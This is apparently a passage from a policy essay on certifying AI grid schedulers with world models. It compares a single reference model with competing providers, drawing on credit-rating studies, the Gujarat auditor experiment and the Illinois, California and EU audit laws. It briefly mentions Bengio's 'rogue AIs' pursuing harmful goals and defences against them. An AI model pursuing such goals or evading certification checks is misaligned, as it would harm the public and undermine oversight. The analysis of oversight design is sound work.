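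These weaknesses are easier to fix than a gap in a world model. A rule for combining three numbers takes only a few lines of code, which experts can read and perhaps prove correct. If each provider signs and publishes its own result, anyone can repeat the calculation and spot a certificate that contradicts those results. The part that prepares the questions is longer and needs more judgement, so each provider could add its own conditions to the common list to prevent one omission from affecting every model.

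### Whether a pooled ensemble is still a monoculture

An ensemble that one body runs for every certificate is a monoculture by the usual definition, because the same algorithm makes all the decisions. Hedden and Raghavan also apply the term to their pooled arrangement, which did best in their simulations. They point out that a single algorithm can always match a polyculture by copying what each member of the polyculture would have decided.

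The definition does not specify a pooling rule, and the behaviour of such an ensemble in certification depends on that rule. One ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan discuss gives each job candidate the highest score from any of the algorithms, which can work well in hiring. A certifier that copied this rule would accept the most favourable safety assessment from any provider, which is the most dangerous way to pool assessments.

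With a veto or a majority vote, the ensemble can compensate for a gap in one model, but not for a gap that all the models share. The body that runs the ensemble is also a single point of failure, because it could suffer an outage, lose its signing key or receive a government order to stop. If thirty regulators each ran one model, the system would survive the loss of one regulator, but no regulator would notice when its model disagreed with the others. A single body that runs every model on every scheduler would see all the disagreements.

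It could also lose that advantage gradually. To save money, it might buy one set of grid records for all the models, or drop a model that keeps raising objections nobody can confirm. Each step would make the results more consistent and the ensemble more like a single model, even though the number of providers stayed the same or fell by only one. A regulator could watch for this by measuring β on new test cases every year. It could also require each provider to keep a working copy of its model outside the pool and the authority to issue temporary certificates, so that the grids could still renew their certificates if the central body failed.

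## How competition between providers could help or harm

A monoculture can develop without anyone planning it. The savings that might lead a central body to drop its extra models would also influence thirty grids that each choose their own provider.

### Why a market may settle on one model

Suppose that there are thirty grids, each with one scheduler to check. A world model of the grid costs $90 million a year to maintain, and checking each scheduler with it costs $1 million a year. A provider that serves all thirty grids can cover its costs by charging each of them $4 million a year. If three providers with their own models serve ten grids each, they have to charge $10 million. A provider that gains many more customers than the others can therefore undercut them until they leave the market.

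On the same made-up figures, divided provision seems to be poor value. Having all three providers check every scheduler raises the cost only from $10 million to $12 million per grid, because most of the money goes on maintaining three models. A country that uses only one model per grid therefore pays most of the cost of three checks per scheduler but gets only one.

The largest provider also has an advantage in data. Each grid it serves sends it operating records, including cases where a monitor found a forecast was wrong. A provider needs such cases to improve its model, and a better model attracts more grids. A newcomer can buy weather records, but it can't buy the records of wrong forecasts that a competitor has collected over ten years.

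Regulators may add to the concentration by deciding whose certificates count. This happened with credit ratings, which are assessments of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission designates the agencies whose ratings banks and insurers can use to meet its rules and those of other regulators. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that this may make it harder for new agencies to enter. Ten agencies had the designation by 2008, but one of the Commission's members complained that three of them held more than 90% of the market.

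If grid operators and insurers are cautious, developers will want the certificate those organisations trust most, which is usually the one they know best. This gives developers a reason to choose the same provider. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, each can choose sensibly and still add to a shared risk that none of them considers. But a developer who needs a certificate only because the law requires one may look for the cheapest and most lenient provider. Competition could therefore reward either rigour or leniency, depending on whether the people who rely on certificates can tell a good one from a bad one.

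### The case for several providers

Rival providers have a reason to look for each other's errors. If provider B can show that provider A's model leaves out the link between cold weather and gas supply, it may win A's customers. For this to work, B must be able to query A's model or examine its certificates, and customers must care about what B finds. If the providers certify different systems, B might never see the schedulers that A clears. B is also unlikely to notice the gap if its own model has the same one, and if it does discover the gap in both, it may prefer to correct its own model quietly. Rivalry is therefore good at exposing errors that only one provider makes, but much less good at exposing errors they all share.

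Another argument for having several providers is that a regulator can replace one that fails. Even before a failure, a regulator can't credibly threaten to suspend a provider that the country can't manage without. But the remaining providers need spare capacity to take over. If three providers serve ten grids each and one loses its licence, the other two must each take on five more, an increase of 50%. With only one provider, the regulator could instead keep a working copy of its model, which would help if the provider went bankrupt but not if the model itself was at fault.

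Having several providers might also prevent one body from deciding what counts as safe. Society is meant to set that limit in the safety specification, but the judgements of whoever builds the world model can determine whether a system passes. In the earlier example with two theories about a grid, the scheduler passed when the certifier averaged them and failed when it used the more cautious one. A sole provider that made this choice would be setting national policy, perhaps without anyone noticing. If several providers assessed the same scheduler, their different results would at least make the choice visible.

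However, three companies are not much more democratic than one if developers can choose among them, because the developers then decide how cautious the country will be. The democratic argument for several providers works only if somebody else assigns the provider or if every scheduler has to satisfy more than one.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who originated the Scientist AI, has argued against relying on one organisation, though in a different context. His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. They would develop AI systems to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person gave them those goals. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the laboratories.

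Bengio uses the phrase "single point of failure" for several dangers. One is that a laboratory might create a rogue AI, deliberately or by accident. If the laboratories have been sharing their progress, the others will have defensive AIs at least as capable as the rogue one. Another danger is that a single powerful authority might control all the laboratories, which their independence from governments is meant to prevent. He also worries that a commercial laboratory might make an important discovery and keep it to itself.

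These arguments are about the balance of power, not about a certifier that makes an honest mistake, but some of his reasoning applies to that case too. He writes that research thrives when groups pursue different approaches independently. He also compares democratic decisions to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible interpretation, and dictators to learning systems that consider only one. A regulator that consults several models is closer to the Bayesian approach.

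Other parts of Bengio's proposal for a network of laboratories would cause problems in certification. Sharing progress keeps any one laboratory from getting too far ahead, but providers that share their data and methods will also tend to share their errors. Bengio wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods secret so that an enemy can't design attacks around them, but outsiders would find it hard to check an equally secretive certifier. He also warns that licensing only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems could give them too much power. Strict licensing of certifiers could have the same effect. An umbrella organisation would also coordinate the laboratories and set safety standards for all of them, so the network wouldn't be a free market.

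In a later blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that no single person, corporation or government should be able to abuse the power of artificial general intelligence. His statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website traces several threats to democracy to the concentration of power. Both passages are about who controls powerful AI, so using them to support having competing certifiers is an inference.

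One organisation, LawZero, is developing the Scientist AI. This is consistent with the 2023 proposal, because other laboratories could later build their own versions, preferably without copying LawZero's design.

### The case for one reference model

Supporters of a single reference can argue first that it makes decisions more consistent. Suppose two nearly identical grids buy the same scheduler, and provider A clears it for one while provider B refuses it for the other. The developer doesn't know what to correct, and the second grid's customers may wonder why the first grid is allowed to use it. Becker and Milbourn describe a similar need for consistency in finance, where many pension funds can hold only bonds above a certain rating. Such a rule works only if the rating keeps the same meaning over time.

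Providers can follow a common standard while using different models. They could all use the same safety limit, the same definition of a blackout and the same minimum list of test conditions. Their estimates would still differ, but those differences can reveal errors that would go unnoticed if every estimate came from one model.

A single model would also attract more scrutiny. Suppose sixty outside experts are willing to look for flaws, and each has a 2% chance of finding a particular one. If they all examine the same model, the chance that at least one finds it is 70%. If they split equally among three models and only one has the flaw, the chance falls to 33%.

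But if all three models have the same flaw, it doesn't matter which of them an expert examines. The chance that somebody finds it is again 70%, and everyone can benefit if the finder publishes it. Dividing the experts therefore lowers the chance of detection most for flaws that only one model has, but rival providers and comparisons between models can also catch those. The argument for concentrated scrutiny also assumes that the provider lets outsiders examine its model. A monopolist has less need to allow this than a newcomer that wants to win people's trust.

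With one model, a flaw also has to be corrected in only one place, which is an advantage once the provider accepts that the flaw exists. But a sole provider has a strong reason to dispute it, because accepting it could void every certificate in the country. A competitor whose model doesn't have the flaw would have a strong reason to keep raising it.

The last argument for a single provider is that developers can't look for a more lenient one. Suppose there are three providers, two of which each wrongly clear 2% of unsafe schedulers, while the third clears 20%. Developers will soon learn which provider is most lenient. If they take all the unsafe schedulers there, 20% get through. If they can also try the other two after a refusal, and the providers' errors are independent, about 23% get through. A single provider as good as either of the stricter two would clear only 2%.

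This kind of shopping requires that developers be free to choose their provider, so a regulator could have several providers and still prevent it by removing that choice. Competition can also lower standards less directly. The best-known evidence comes from a market where borrowers had little opportunity to shop.

### What happened when a third rating agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A smaller agency, Fitch, then expanded quickly, partly through mergers. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. The companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, while investors use them for free, so an agency may be tempted to please the companies.

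Becker and Milbourn tested whether ratings by Moody's and S&P changed more in industries where Fitch's share grew more. They allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. Between the first and second halves of their 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in one group of transport industries.

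The older agencies' ratings rose with Fitch's market share. For an increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 14 percentage points, the estimated effect on companies' ratings was equivalent to raising one company in five by one step on the scale. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced the estimate to about one company in nine. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one bond in 17.

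Ratings also became less informative, explaining less of the difference in bond yields (the returns investors demand for taking a risk) and predicting default less well. In one version of the analysis, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely as those with an investment-grade rating to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

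Becker and Milbourn considered whether ratings shopping could explain this. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all publicly issued taxable corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the company paid, so a company could add a Fitch rating but could not avoid the other two. Bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, the opposite of the pattern across industries.

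They think the more likely cause is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a certifier can gain $3 million by clearing a doubtful scheduler, with a 5% chance that someone exposes the decision and ruins its business. If the certifier has no competitors and its future profits are worth $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million, which is more than it would gain. If competition has cut those profits to $20 million, the expected loss is only $1 million, so clearing the scheduler becomes profitable.

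Fitch's growth was not random, so something else may have caused both the growth and the change in ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so it had not simply moved into industries hard to assess. As a further test, they used the growth predicted from its 1995 share alone, which later events could not have influenced. The causal claim is still open to dispute. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the relation between competition and ratings with its own controls for this problem, and weighed the competition explanation against the view that agencies won't risk their reputations by inflating ratings.

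Evidence from other markets is mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance ratings which found that S&P's entry as a second agency made ratings more informative. They also cite evidence that competition helps among stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and soon find out whether their forecasts were right. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that ratings by Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. Stronger regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

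AI certification would resemble bond rating in the most relevant ways, since the developer would probably pay for it and a mistake might not show for years. But the Fitch study compares two strong agencies with three and includes no monopoly, so it is poor evidence for having just one provider. Becker and Milbourn themselves suggest that reputation works best with modest competition.

Fitch's arrival also changed how the investment bank Lehman Brothers combined ratings in an index that separated investment-grade bonds from riskier ones. Until July 2005, the index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings, so either agency could keep a bond out of the investment-grade group. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so Fitch and one other agency could overrule the third. A certifier could make the same change without noticing its effect. If each model independently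 misses 5% of unsafe schedulers, requiring clearance from both of two models lets through 0.25% of the unsafe schedulers. Adding a third model while still requiring only two clearances raises that figure to about 0.7%.

### Auditors who no longer depended on their clients

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the auditor would have had to spend on the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

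Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of these in the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

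- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 rupees on average under the old system.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

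Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The difference remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself, using audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so better incentives seem to explain the change rather than a better group of auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had most to fear from the regulator.

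This is stronger evidence than the Fitch study, because plants were chosen at random for the new system. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Higher pay alone does not stop a plant from offering something extra for a good report, and repeat measurements do little if auditors still depend on plants to hire them again. Assigning auditors at random isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus also helped.

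The auditors in the experiment could have found the truth but didn't report it, whereas a provider with a gap in its world model may be unable to find it. The engineering colleges used the same measuring methods as the auditors, so a fault in those methods would have affected both sets of readings and gone unnoticed. Similarly, a second team that reran a provider's model could catch skipped tests or misreported results, but it would reproduce every error in the model.

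The accuracy bonus would also be hard to copy. An inspector can take another sample of a plant's waste water ten days later, but nobody can directly measure a blackout risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. If the regulator used another provider's estimate as the standard, it would reward agreement rather than accuracy. A provider whose model included the link between cold and gas might estimate a risk of 1 in 50, while the comparison model gave 1 in 2,500. The provider with the better model would then lose its bonus, and all providers would have a reason to copy the comparison model. It would be better to base the bonus on forecasts that can be checked against measurements, such as hourly line temperatures, or on whether providers find known hazards that engineers have secretly built into test schedulers.

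### Designs for a plural system

The table compares five designs by the arrangement each one suits. The first four are meant to keep providers honest or reveal their individual mistakes, while the fifth is meant to make those mistakes differ from one provider to another.

| Design | Where it fits | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory second model | Overlapping provision | Gives every scheduler another assessment | Adds little if both models have the same gap |
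| Random assignment | Mainly divided provision | Stops developers from choosing a lenient provider | Some schedulers still get a poor provider |
| Payment through a common fund | Both | Stops payment from depending on a developer's goodwill | A guaranteed fee may reward careless work |
| Published disagreements | Overlapping provision | Shows where at least one model is wrong | Silent on errors that all the models share |
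| Limits on shared data | Both, but most useful with overlap | Makes identical gaps less likely | May make each model less accurate |

Random assignment would reduce the harm in the shopping example but wouldn't remove it. If each of the three providers gets a third of the unsafe schedulers, 8% pass on average, compared with 20% if developers take them all to the lenient provider. Refused developers must not be able to enter the draw again, because repeated draws would eventually bring most unsafe schedulers to the lenient provider. The regulator could send revised versions back to the provider that refused the original and give any later provider a record of the refusal.

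If all three providers had to clear every scheduler and their errors were independent, about 1 in 12,500 unsafe schedulers would pass. The lenient provider would then do little damage, since nothing could pass without the other two. A second model could come from the same certifier, but the developer shouldn't choose it. The regulator could draw two providers at random from a list of five, which combines overlap with random assignment. It could also follow the Gujarat experiment and order a second assessment for only 20% of schedulers. With the made-up costs from the start of this section, that would lower the price only from $12 million to $10.2 million per grid. Sampling makes more sense if each check is expensive and the models are cheap to maintain.

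A common fund could charge every grid according to its size and pay providers a flat fee for each assessment. Providers would then have less reason to clear a doubtful scheduler to keep a client. The flat fee would also protect their profits from a price war, which should help if Becker and Milbourn are right about reputation. But a provider that receives the same fee for good and bad work can save money by doing less. The regulator would need to repeat some assessments, as in Gujarat, and reduce a careless provider's share of future work. A government that controlled the fund could also put pressure on every provider at once.

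Published disagreements are useful only if they are genuine. If providers can see each other's estimates before submitting their own, a provider with an unusual result may move towards the others to avoid embarrassment. Each should submit a sealed estimate with its reasons, and the regulator should open them all together. A full public explanation of a disagreement could show developers how to exploit a weak model. The regulator might publish the two estimates immediately and withhold the details until the provider at fault has corrected its model. Under divided provision, where each provider certifies different systems, there would normally be no disagreements to publish, although providers could exchange a sample of their schedulers once a year to compare estimates.

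Limits on shared data need the most care, because it would be foolish to forbid two providers to learn from the same Texas storm. A better rule would let all providers use the common records but require each to add evidence the others don't have, such as cold-chamber tests of gas equipment or records from another country. The extra evidence is most useful when several providers assess the same scheduler, because one may notice a hazard that the others miss.

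### What current audit laws cover

The new American laws on AI audits deal mainly with auditors who review a company's safety practices or its AI systems. None of them sets up certification by world model, but they show which kinds of independence legislators have considered.

Illinois has gone furthest in regulating AI audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays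 the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

The Act also requires auditors to have relevant expertise. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a Republican leader complained during the debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor, and that legislators later clarified who could qualify. The Act does not limit how many auditors may use the same model or testing tool. Auditors must describe their methods in the report, so a regulator could in principle compare those methods. But the developer may remove trade secrets from the copy it publishes and sends to the state, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

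California's SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which a state agency will designate as competent to assess AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they must be free of the assessed company's control and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. No company has to use one. An organisation that applies must list the benchmarks, technologies and methods it plans to use, and report any later changes. The agency could therefore discover that all its approved organisations rely on the same model, but the law doesn't require it to check for this or act on it. The agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, to promote consistency and comparability, which is sensible for ordinary audits but could encourage organisations to use the same methods.

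An earlier version of the law would have given developers much more reason to choose a lenient certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that gave developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model, so even a lenient certificate would have protected them in court. The enacted law contains no such immunity and treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

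The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version barred auditors from auditing companies in which they had a financial interest beyond their fee, and required them to keep records for at least ten years. These measures address conflicts of interest and poor documentation, but they would not stop every registered auditor from using the same world model.

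The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also focuses on organisational and financial independence. Some high-risk systems must be assessed by a "notified body", an approved organisation that is independent of the developer and its competitors. However, the Act doesn't limit how many notified bodies may rely on the same model. Developers can generally choose their notified body, but a body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must inform the others, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A developer must also declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. This stops it from approaching several at once, but it also means that each system gets only one assessment under the ordinary procedure, as it would under divided provision.
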